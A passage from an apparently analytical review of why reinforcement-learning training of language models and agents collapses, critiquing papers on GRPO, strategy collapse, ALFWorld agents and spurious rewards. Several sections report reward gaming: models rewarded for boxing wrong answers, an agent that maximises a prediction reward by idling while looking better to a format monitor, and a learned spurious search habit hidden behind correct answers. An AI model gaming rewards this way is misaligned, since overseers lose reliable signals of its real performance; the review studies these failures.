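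| Updates | Method A | Method B | Wrong | B's share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 76.0% | 9.5% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 7.9% |

B becomes less common only because it started out less common than A. This hardly matters on this problem, where pass@256 is still practically 100%, but it would matter on a problem that only B can solve if the preference for A carried over. A fall in pass@256 on held-out problems therefore requires training on some problems to affect answers to others, as in the runs where one popular answer spread.

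### Which problems cause the loss

If a policy solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is almost 1, so further training can hardly raise it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that only problems with no success in eight attempts can still add to pass@256. They tested this by training separate models on problems with exactly zero, one, four or eight successes. Training on the problems with no successes raised pass@256 above its starting value on two hard benchmarks. Training on the other groups tended to lower it, and the losses grew with the number of successes.

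However, the experiment confounds the difficulty of the problems with the sign of the updates, because the update consists only of penalties when all eight attempts fail and only of reinforcement when all eight succeed. Zhu and colleagues had already found that training on failures alone preserves pass@256 and training on successes alone reduces it, so the result could reflect the sign of the updates as much as the difficulty of the problems. The zero-success group also includes problems that the policy can sometimes solve. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts.

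Stopping early was a simpler remedy. In a run that gave successes less weight than failures, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 78.5% before training, 77.4% after five epochs and 73.7% after twenty. Ordinary accuracy was 2.2 points lower at five epochs than at twenty. The researchers' own method skips problems that the policy solves at least half the time and concentrates on those it rarely solves. The method kept pass@256 at or above its starting value on all four benchmarks, but its ordinary accuracy on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. All these results come from one run per method.

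Twenty passes through correct labels thus produced a plateau and a loss of variety. The loss of variety could explain a collapse only if it continued until it reduced ordinary accuracy as well.

### Collapse to a single strategy

Huang and colleagues argue in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that this happens. Their baselines on AIME 2026 improved and then collapsed. They define a strategy by how rollouts affect one another in training. They take the gradient of each rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The dot product of two of these gradients estimates how much reinforcing one rollout raises the probability of the other. Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one makes the other more likely and if both respond similarly to updates on all the other rollouts.

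These groups correspond roughly to mathematical methods. When a language model sorted correct MATH-500 solutions by method, solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different ones. The researchers also report that distinct strategies became increasingly hard to elicit with prompts as training went on.

They explain the collapse with two theorems. According to the first, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all of the policy's probability for a question on one strategy. The proof assumes a very small learning rate, long outputs, and accuracy that stays above zero and below 100%. The second theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies, counted over the whole test set, that a given accuracy requires:

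$$|\mathcal{S}| \ge C\,m\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

Here N is the number of test questions, P is the accuracy, and m is the smallest number of strategies that any question starts with. γ limits how often an answer to one question could also be the answer to another, and C depends on how probable the strategies were at the start. The researchers reason that training reduces the number of strategies until it falls below this minimum, and accuracy then has to drop.

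The formula doesn't seem to support that conclusion. If each of the 30 AIME problems starts with four equally likely strategies and γ is zero, then with the constant from the proof, an accuracy of 43% requires only about six strategies in total. A policy that kept only one strategy per problem would still have 30, and one sound method per problem is enough to solve them all.

The first theorem also conflicts with the proof of the second. In that proof, the probability of any output changes over the period covered by a fraction of roughly the learning rate times the output length. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 8,192 tokens, that is under 1%. Under the first theorem, nearly all the probability moves to one strategy within the same period. This conflict exists at any level of accuracy, so it cannot explain why accuracy falls.

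The experiments are more informative than the theorems. To detect concentration during training, the researchers measure how well the gradients of a question's rollouts line up:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

where v_i is the gradient of rollout i's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. The index is about 1 for unrelated rollouts and 16 for sixteen identical ones. In a GRPO run, it passed an alarm threshold of 1.013 early in training and surged later, before accuracy collapsed. The surge supports the claim that rollouts became more alike before the fall. The alarm itself is weaker evidence, because 1.013 is still very close to the value for unrelated rollouts.

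### What the collapsed models wrote

Two published outputs from collapsed models look different. In one, the model was asked for the eighth term of a geometric sequence. It correctly reached 273375/703125, which simplifies to 243/625, but then boxed 9/25. In the other, the model repeatedly reached the correct option on a physics question about particle decay but never stopped. It kept writing "wait" and checking the result with further derivations, including an approximation it didn't need.

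In the physics output, the model tried several methods and most of them worked, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of all strategies but one. It had lost the ability to finish. The output resembles the repetitive ones in Cheng and colleagues' run, which also continued until they hit the length limit. Two examples can't show how common either failure was.

These runs also gave a wrong answer a reward of 0.1 if it was in the required box. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the bonus's small size doesn't matter when it is the only difference between them. If all sixteen rollouts are wrong and half of them contain a box, the boxed ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as if the boxed answers had been right. Training therefore rewards the policy for boxing any answer to a problem it cannot solve. This could explain the hasty "9/25" but not the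 endless physics answer.

### Keeping several strategies alive

The remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model suggests four methods for each problem, without doing any calculations. The policy then generates rollouts from each suggestion. During training, a penalty discourages any of the four methods from growing faster than the others. The algorithm measures how much the average log-probability of each method's correct solutions has grown since the start, and a softmax converts the four growth figures into shares. The penalty then pushes each method by 1/4 minus its share. If one method has grown by 2 and the others not at all, their shares are 71% and about 10% each, so the penalty pushes the first down by 0.46 and each of the others up by 0.15.

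With Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best baselines, a difference of about four problems out of 30. It remained stable where the baselines collapsed. GRPO with the suggested methods but without the penalty scored 43.3%, so the benefit did not come from the suggestions alone.

This is good evidence that the balancing penalty helps, and it fits the idea that a loss of strategies causes collapse. But the penalty also raises the probability of correct solutions that have fallen behind, which might stabilise a run whatever method those solutions use. A control that balanced random groups of correct solutions could separate the two effects. Mesh Learning also kept the reward for boxed wrong answers, so that reward alone cannot have been enough to cause a collapse.

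Huang and colleagues acknowledge that concentration does not always lead to collapse. GPQA-Diamond is an exception, because different questions share the same four answer letters and the second theorem's condition does not hold. They also expect some runs elsewhere to avoid collapse, since the first theorem holds only with high probability.

### Memorising a handful of problems

Training on very few problems is a more extreme form of repetition. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight mathematics problems with correct answers, using every problem eight times in each step. They recorded the saturation step, at which training reward first reached 99% of its maximum, and how much accuracy had improved by then.

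| Starting model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on a science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models which saturate quickly memorise the answers, while those that saturate slowly learn reasoning that transfers. The contrast between Llama and Qwen fits this, but the saturation step is not an exact guide, since the Qwen model that saturated sooner gained slightly more on MATH-500 than the other Qwen model.

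A test with wrong labels supports the claim about memorising. The researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost as quickly when most labels were wrong as when all were right, which suggests it could learn to give the labelled answer without working it out. Its accuracy on other problems suffered once half the labels were wrong, whereas the Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong.

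The best predictor of these differences was the faithfulness of the model's reasoning before training, meaning whether the reasoning supports the final answer, as judged by another language model. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, so more of Llama's correct answers were flawed positives. Llama's outputs were also more varied, which suggests that variety alone does not protect a model from memorising.

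The share of faithful answers clearly separated the models only in mathematics. In science it was high for all of them, and on graph problems Llama and Qwen had similar shares. There the researchers had to count how many different kinds of faithful reasoning a model produced. Their predictor therefore combines faithfulness and variety, and they chose it after seeing which models did well.

They also tried to change faithfulness directly. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Base, they fine-tuned one version on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems and another on the final solutions alone. The version trained on reasoning was more faithful, saturated later and learned more from the eight problems. It did best when they had first trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. So earlier training on reasoning helps, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because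 the reasoning data contained almost four times as many tokens as the solutions and also taught the model to write long answers.

Memorising led to poor transfer in these runs, but Rahman and colleagues describe diminishing returns after saturation, with no collapse. GRPO limits the damage because problems that the policy always solves stop producing updates. The paper does report collapses in other runs, where the reward came from the model's own votes or confidence.

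### Thousands of steps without a collapse

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that long training need not end in collapse, in *JustRL*. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using plain GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. They used no KL or length penalty and kept the settings fixed throughout. One model trained for 4,380 steps and the other for 3,440, which is about 66 and 52 passes through the data at 256 problems per step.

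Both models improved steadily. The first, a Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, went from 28% to 58% on AIME 2024 in tests run during training, and its average over nine benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. The second went from 56.7% to 64.3%. In the first run, entropy fluctuated between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training without a lasting trend. Outputs shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 in the first thousand steps and then stayed at that length.

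These scores measure ordinary accuracy, so the models could have lost some variety, as the model in Yuan and colleagues' run did. But 66 passes with no fall in accuracy is strong evidence that repeated training on correct labels doesn't inevitably cause collapse. The researchers also found that adding a length penalty or a more elaborate answer checker could make results worse by reducing exploration. They suggest that some of the field's stabilising techniques address problems caused by other techniques.

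### Why the outcomes differed

| | Yuan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | *JustRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Plateau, less variety | Collapse | Steady gains |
| Model size | 7 billion | About 4 and 7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Problems per parameter update | 128 | 32 | 64 |
| Rollouts per problem | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Longest output, in tokens | 3,072 | 1,024 to 8,192 | About 15,000 |
| Reward for a wrong boxed answer | None | 0.1 | None |

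The learning rate doesn't explain the difference, because all three groups used 10⁻⁶. A higher rate can reduce accuracy. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised it to 10⁻⁵ in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by roughly 30%. Clipping doesn't explain the difference either, because the DAPO baseline that collapsed had the same raised upper limit as JustRL. Nor does the missing KL penalty, since GRPO also collapsed on AIME 2026 with the penalty.

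The starting model probably matters. In their study of rare tokens, Liu and colleagues applied the JustRL recipe to Qwen3 base models, with a similar number of problems and the same number of rollouts, and entropy often exploded. The original JustRL models had already been trained on long reasoning, which also helped Llama in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But such training doesn't always prevent collapse. Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning both produced long reasoning before Huang and colleagues trained them, and their baselines still collapsed.

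That leaves the output limit, the format reward, and numerical mismatches between sampling and training software as the main candidates. Batch size is a weaker candidate because JustRL averaged each update over 512 rollouts, the same number as in the runs that collapsed. JustRL split each step's 256 problems among four updates, so those rollouts came from 64 problems instead of 32. JustRL's output limit was nearly twice the average length of its early answers. A limit of 8,192 tokens would have cut off many of those answers and penalised them as wrong, even when the reasoning was sound so far.

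Wang and colleagues found that a model's parameters and the log-probabilities of its tokens change almost linearly during most of training, so later updates mainly amplify directions set early on. When they extrapolated the log-probabilities from earlier checkpoints past the point where the actual run collapsed, the extrapolated model did better than the trained one. This method improved final performance by an average of 4.2% across mathematics and programming benchmarks.

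The extrapolated model went further in the original direction without collapsing, which suggests that the real run had changed direction and that its collapse didn't come simply from going too far. Noisy updates or a change in what earned reward would explain this more easily than the steady narrowing that Yuan and colleagues describe. However, extrapolating token probabilities differs from continuing to change the parameters, so the comparison doesn't rule out a narrowing that does harm only past some threshold.

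## Agents that collapsed, and attempts to bring them back

Language models can also act as agents, which take many actions and see the result of each before choosing the next. Some agents have collapsed until they completed no tasks, which makes them a hard test of whether a collapse is irreversible. "Irreversible" can mean that the run does not recover if training continues unchanged, that the collapsed model does not recover under other settings, or that even returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse does not help.

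### An agent that learned to be predictable

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent earned 10 points for completing a task within 50 steps and nothing otherwise. Because successes were rare, Wang added a small reward for prediction. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether it would see certain objects, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The reward for step t was

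$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

where Φ_t is the prediction score and λ was 0.1. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to λ times the last score minus the first. The total can never exceed 0.1, which is a hundredth of the reward for success.

GRPO can turn even such a small reward into a large advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. When all four attempts at a task fail, they earn the same task reward, and only the prediction rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions differ. Suppose four steps earn prediction rewards of +0.04, 0, 0 and −0.04. Their standard deviation is 0.028, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Cutting λ to a tenth shrinks the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. Wang's software pooled every step of all four attempts, up to 200 in total, which allows larger advantages.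 The measured advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, and they were about the same in a run with λ at 0.01 as in one with λ at 0.1.

| Model size | Peak of the early gain | Decline begins | First validation with no successes | Final success without the prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | Step 15–20 | Step 30 | 17.9% |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | About step 45 | Step 85 | 42.9% |
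| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | About step 48 | Step 65 | 45.0% |

The early gain was only a faster start than the control run's, since neither peak exceeded the control's final score. Each peak also comes from only 32 attempts. By the end, all three agents predicted perfectly but used all 50 steps without completing any task. Wang replayed twelve episodes each with a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made far fewer invalid moves (0.5% against 17.3%), so a developer monitoring only the formatting of its actions would have thought it had improved.

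Wang then removed the suspected causes one at a time from the four-billion-parameter run. When Wang subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the agent kept its prediction reward and averaged 51.6% over the last six validations during training, compared with 49.5% for the control. These averages differ from the table's final scores, which come from a separate test on 140 tasks. When Wang instead discarded the groups in which every attempt failed, the average was 39.6%. Replacing the prediction score with random numbers of matching variance lowered success to 23.4%, but it never settled at zero. Amplified noise therefore lowers success by itself, but complete collapse seems to require a reward the agent can learn to obtain.

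The choice of algorithm mattered for the same reason. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division by the group's standard deviation, also collapsed. Three algorithms that do not divide by it did not collapse under the same prediction reward, though Wang ran each only once. The collapse also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the larger version of WebShop, the agent's performance was similar to the control's for about 60 steps and then fell to zero.

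As the spurious-feature explanation predicts, prediction accuracy in these runs was already near its maximum before success declined, and removing the amplified reward prevented the collapse. But Wang had rewarded predictability directly, so the agent did not pick it up as an accidental feature of successful attempts. The prediction reward also did not last. Once every prediction is perfect, Φ stops changing, so the prediction reward falls to zero along with the task reward.

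### The guess about model size

Wang published a cryptographic hash of each prediction before the relevant run finished, so readers can check that the prediction came first. One prediction, that weaker models would collapse earlier and the largest would collapse last, was wrong. The largest model reached zero 20 steps before the middle one. Wang now describes the timing as a race between learning to predict and learning the task, with larger models faster at both.

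The evidence is too thin to establish whether larger models collapse earlier or later. A second run of the four-billion-parameter model, with a different random seed, first had no successes in validation at about step 55. Two more runs of that model, with larger groups, reached zero at steps 80 and 135. The single run of the largest model reached zero at step 65, which is within the range for the four-billion-parameter model alone.

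### Three failed rescues

| Agent | What Wang changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, from step 30 | Nothing, for 120 more steps | No recovery |
| 4 billion, from the start | λ faded from 0.1 to 0 over the whole run | Collapsed, with no recovery in the last 30 steps |
| 4 billion, second seed, 70 steps after its first zero | Stopped dividing by the standard deviation, for 50 steps | No successes in 11 validations |

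The 120 extra steps show irreversibility only in the weakest sense, that a collapse persists if nothing changes.

Fading the reward was a less severe test than it appears. The agent began to decline when λ was still about 0.068. Wang treats the last 30 steps, with λ below 0.01, as practically ordinary GRPO, but that is true only if the prediction scores had already stopped varying. By Wang's algebra, a smaller λ doesn't weaken the amplified advantages until other differences between attempts outweigh the prediction rewards, and a run with λ fixed at 0.01 also collapsed.

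Changing the normalisation is the best of the three tests. It reduced the magnitude of the advantages from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, which removed the amplification, yet the agent completed none of 352 validation attempts. The agent probably had no successes left to learn from, and no normalisation can produce a preference for success from attempts that all fail. In two other runs, Wang found that the share of groups in which every attempt failed reached 100% at the time of the collapse.

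This shows irreversibility in the second sense only for the settings that Wang tried. None of the rescue attempts gave the agent successful attempts to learn from, for instance through demonstrations or easier tasks, and none went back to an earlier checkpoint. When Wang instead faded the reward to zero during the period of early gain, before the decline, the agent did not collapse and averaged 40.1% over its last six validations.

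A related experiment shows that a few validation scores of zero do not prove a permanent collapse. Wang taught the largest model to predict its observations by supervised training. In one of three runs, the agent scored zero in three consecutive validations, then recovered by itself and averaged 72.4% over its last six. Another run stayed at zero for 130 steps, and the third was ahead of all the others at 71.9% before it fell to zero around step 85. These collapses must have had a different cause, because the training used no prediction reward.

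### Why entropy came back and behaviour did not

The agents' entropy fell as they declined and rose again after they had collapsed, to 0.39, 0.44 and 0.52 from the smallest model to the largest. The original models' entropies rank in the same order. The KL penalty in Wang's recipe may explain the recovery. While the rewards distinguished between attempts, they could outweigh the penalty's pull towards the original model. After the collapse, the rewards no longer distinguished between attempts, so the penalty could spread the next-token probabilities out again. The run with the fading reward supports this explanation, since its entropy recovered to the same level (0.44) as in the run with a constant reward.

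The agent's behaviour did not recover, because entropy measures the choice of tokens only in the situations the agent encounters. An agent can vary its wording more and still repeat one action in one room. The algorithm also computes the KL penalty on the agent's own attempts, so the penalty probably does little to correct its behaviour in rooms it no longer enters. A stronger penalty or a much longer run might still restore the agent's behaviour. The original model must have completed some tasks, or the control runs would have had nothing to learn from.

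### Code models that partly recovered

Restarting with a different reward worked better in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with four rewards based on its own confidence. By step 100, its outputs had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. The researchers then trained the checkpoints from steps 50 and 105 for 40 more steps each with GRPO, using test cases to check the programs. GRPO from scratch reached 15.4% accuracy. Some of the figures below are the highest values reached during those 40 steps.

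| What the first reward favoured | Entropy at step 105 | Accuracy after restart from step 50 | Accuracy after restart from step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions far from uniform (self-certainty) | 0.14 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| A wide gap between the two likeliest tokens | 0.13 | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Low entropy at each token | 0.13 | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| High probability of the chosen tokens | 0.08 | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% |

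Two of the four late restarts recovered nearly as well as the early ones. The researchers still conclude in their main text that GRPO cannot recover the late checkpoints, and they attribute this to the loss of entropy. The table doesn't fit that explanation well, because the self-certainty checkpoint, which did not recover, had as much entropy as the two that did.

With three of the four rewards, there was also little lost accuracy to recover. Accuracy had peaked at 15% to 17% and later settled at about 13% to 14%. With self-certainty, it fell much further, to 9.3% by step 200. The benchmark has 279 problems with four attempts at each, so chance can move a score by about a point. The restarts are clearer evidence that agents can recover from very short, overconfident outputs than that they can recover from a large loss of accuracy.

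Unlike Wang's agents, these models still solved some problems. If a model has a 13% chance of solving each problem, 89% of groups of 16 programs contain at least one correct program, which a true reward can reinforce. A better reward may therefore reverse a collapse as long as the model still succeeds occasionally. No experiment has yet tested this by restarting one run at several points as its success rate falls to zero.

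### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced GSPO, claim that even restarting a GRPO run from a checkpoint saved before the collapse does not rescue it. They call collapse "often irreversible" and report that allowing longer outputs did not help either. They do not say how many runs they restarted, how far back they went or how soon the restarted runs failed.

Their diagnosis suggests that the fault may have been in the algorithm rather than the checkpoints. They attribute the collapse to noise from GRPO's token-level ratios, each of which rests on a single sampled token. In a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, each update also changed about 10% of the experts selected for the same rollout, which made the ratios fluctuate more. None of the changes they tried, such as a different clipping range or new training problems, removes these ratios. If the ratios caused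 the first collapse, a healthy checkpoint would probably collapse again for the same reason.

Restarting one of those checkpoints with GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole answer, would have tested this, but the published curves only compare GSPO with GRPO from the start of training. Huang and colleagues later saw both methods collapse on AIME 2026, so GSPO is not a complete remedy. In the code study, going back to the step-50 checkpoints and training with true rewards did help, bringing two of the four models to within half a point of training from scratch. However, that experiment replaced the harmful reward, while Zheng and colleagues apparently kept the algorithm they suspected.

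### Reasoning that stopped responding to the task

An agent can also fail because its reasoning becomes formulaic. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models in WebShop and on three small games: choosing between gambles with uncertain payoffs (Bandit), pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban) and crossing slippery ice (Frozen Lake). Success in Bandit and Sokoban rose early and then collapsed.

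Early in the Bandit run, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names suggested and how much reward each option might give. Later it repeated the same phrasing every time. The researchers call this an "Echo Trap" and suggest that training reinforced locally rewarded patterns of reasoning until they displaced alternatives. Their evidence is a comparison of early and late outputs, so it is unclear whether the repetition preceded the fall in reward.

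In Frozen Lake, under an algorithm called PPO, the standard deviation of rewards dropped at step 40, which gave some warning before the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban both fell together near step 10, which left no time to react. The gradient later spiked at step 170 in Bandit, step 110 in Sokoban and step 90 in Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues say that these spikes mark an irreversible collapse, but they did not try to rescue any of the agents, so "irreversible" here means only that the runs did not recover by themselves.

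Their remedy was to train only on the starting positions where the agent's rewards varied most. Keeping the most variable 75% delayed the Frozen Lake collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the length of the run. This does not establish that stock phrases caused the collapse, because the filter removes whole positions regardless of what the agent wrote there. The mechanism in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* cannot explain all of these collapses either, because PPO runs also collapsed. PPO estimates the value of each position with a second network and does not divide by the spread of a small group.

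In a follow-up, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe reasoning that looks varied but ignores the input, which they call template collapse. Suppose an agent has four stock explanations and picks one at random for each puzzle. Its explanations for any one puzzle vary, so entropy is high, but they reveal nothing about which puzzle it was solving. The researchers separate the two properties with a standard identity:

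$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

Here X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z|X) is its variety for a given input, and I(X;Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning depends on the input. If the agent picks among four stock explanations with equal probability, whatever the input, H(Z|X) is 1.39 and I(X;Z) is zero. If it instead had one distinct explanation for each of four equally likely puzzles, H(Z|X) would be zero and I(X;Z) would be 1.39.

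To estimate how much the reasoning depends on the input, the researchers compute the probability of a piece of reasoning under every input in the batch. If the reasoning does depend on the input, its probability should usually be highest under its own input. With 64 inputs, pure templates would be matched to the right one only 1.6% of the time. A version of this measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, which makes it a better guide than entropy, though still a rough one.

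Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak reward signals, not rewarded templates. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, they argue, the task reward gives the update little direction, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus act on every input alike and make the model's reasoning more similar across inputs. They found that gradients from the task reward grew with the variance of rewards, while gradients from the penalty and bonus stayed constant. Their derivation omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would turn small differences in reward into large, noisy updates instead of weak ones. Training on the inputs with the most varied rewards helped with or without this division, and it made the reasoning depend more on the input.

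### A collapse confined to one format

Agents that use tools must mark their commands so that software can recognise them. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small Qwen models on tasks that need several tool calls. At first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart. Then the marker that opens a tool call began to appear inside ordinary text. Eventually, most of the model's outputs contained only that marker and the one that ends the agent's turn. Its average success rate fell from 3.5% to zero, and the other model's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

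The researchers then tested the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model on ACEBench, a different set of tool tasks. It scored 0% in the format used in training, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model, and 24.75% in ACEBench's own format, compared with 26.0%. Training had therefore left most of the model's ability to call tools intact but made it inaccessible in one format. Changing the prompt recovered the ability without further training, so a model that scores zero under every setting of a training run may still have the skill in its parameters. The evidence covers only single calls, because both models scored zero on multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's own format.

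Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to reinforcement learning amplifying the markers. The markers did become more frequent, but they do not show that outputs with misplaced markers had earned reward. In a model that rarely succeeds, penalties on failed attempts could also have shifted probability towards the markers, much as falling likelihood can destabilise search agents.

Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct examples prevented the collapse and raised average success to 20.0%, or 25.75% when the examples included written reflections on the agent's mistakes. But the models trained this way did worse than the collapsed one in ACEBench's own format, scoring 8.75% and 12.0%. The alternating training had made their ability depend closely on the format they practised.

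### A learned cue that caused no collapse

An agent can also learn a spurious feature without collapsing. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics questions, where running Python code helps. They added an irrelevant label resembling a web-index entry to every factual question. When they put the same label on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. For an agent trained without labels, the difference was 1.4 percentage points.

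The agent's accuracy on these problems was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only final answers would probably have missed the habit. Training did not correct it because the label had appeared only on questions where searching was useful. Even an unnecessary search does not lower the reward if the agent ignores the result and answers correctly.

Not every cue had this effect. Labels suggesting Python code, attached to the mathematics questions, did little to increase the use of Python on factual questions. During training, the agent's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had barely changed on mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent forms such shortcuts only for a tool it has learned to use well. The meaning of a label also matters, because attaching the code labels to the factual questions instead increased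 searching by at most 3.5 points. Since the experiments covered only two tools, the role of competence is plausible but not established.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The label's effect on searching fell to 0.3 points or less in every test, and accuracy on labelled GSM8K problems rose to 92.8%. Withholding reward from a spurious habit worked here, although the penalty applied to all unnecessary calls, not only those the label had triggered. The habit did limited harm because the agent could search and still solve the problem, whereas Wang's agents had to leave the places they had learned to predict to complete a household task.

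## How the failure is diagnosed across reasoning benchmarks

Before explaining a rise and collapse in accuracy, a researcher has to confirm that both happened, because a benchmark curve alone can be misleading. Some models score much higher after training with random rewards, and on a 30-problem test, an unchanged model's score can rise ten points and fall back by chance.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

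In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points under true rewards. Such rewards often did not improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with two other models. They also tried rewarding wrong answers and rewarding only the format. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

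| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| True | 71.0% | 38.6% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% |
| For wrong answers | 57.0% | 26.4% |
| For format only | 55.3% | 31.5% |

The three uninformative rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 14.5 to 16.7 points, about half the gain from true rewards. Since such different rewards had nearly the same effect, training probably brought out something the model could already do. This may have been better formatting, because rewarding format alone produced most of the gain.

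Shao and colleagues argue that clipping lets a random reward push a policy in a particular direction, even though its positive and negative advantages should cancel. If clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a probability of 90% would reach the upper limit only at 108%. Clipping therefore never blocks updates that raise its probability, but it does block those that lower it once it reaches 72%. As a result, behaviours that are already likely tend to become more frequent. In their Qwen runs, one such behaviour, reasoning by writing computer code without running it, rose in frequency from 65% to over 90%.

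Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy scorers, cites the objection that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to leaked test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

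| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, most of which it could hardly have solved without knowing the missing text. This is strong evidence that the benchmark was in its training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which fits the leakage explanation.

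To test whether leakage caused the gains, the researchers generated new arithmetic expressions from random numbers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made accuracy collapse.

They also found that the starting score was misleadingly low because Qwen's base models do much worse when a chat template (the standard markers around a user's question) surrounds the problem. Much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. A developer can check for this with little compute by scoring the starting model with and without the template.

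### Tasks the model is already good at

Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that a model can gain from uninformative rewards without leakage if it already solves the task in some of its attempts. They measured this fit between model and task with pass@k. One of their examples is the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a logic test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of its truncated problems, but both had high pass@k. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy there from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%.

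Qwen's gain is far too large to be due to chance. Llama's is only about two standard errors if the section has 250 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests. Random rewards did not help on most tasks that the models rarely solved, and Qwen's accuracy on the reasoning test BBH fell by 12.5 points. But on SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 10.2%.

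The Operation result shows that a model can improve without leakage, but leakage may still have contributed on MATH-500, where Qwen had both advantages. The random arithmetic test is also less conclusive than it looks, because Qwen's accuracy drops as the expressions get longer. Both explanations predict little gain on problems that are new to the model and too hard for it.

### Memory that training switches on

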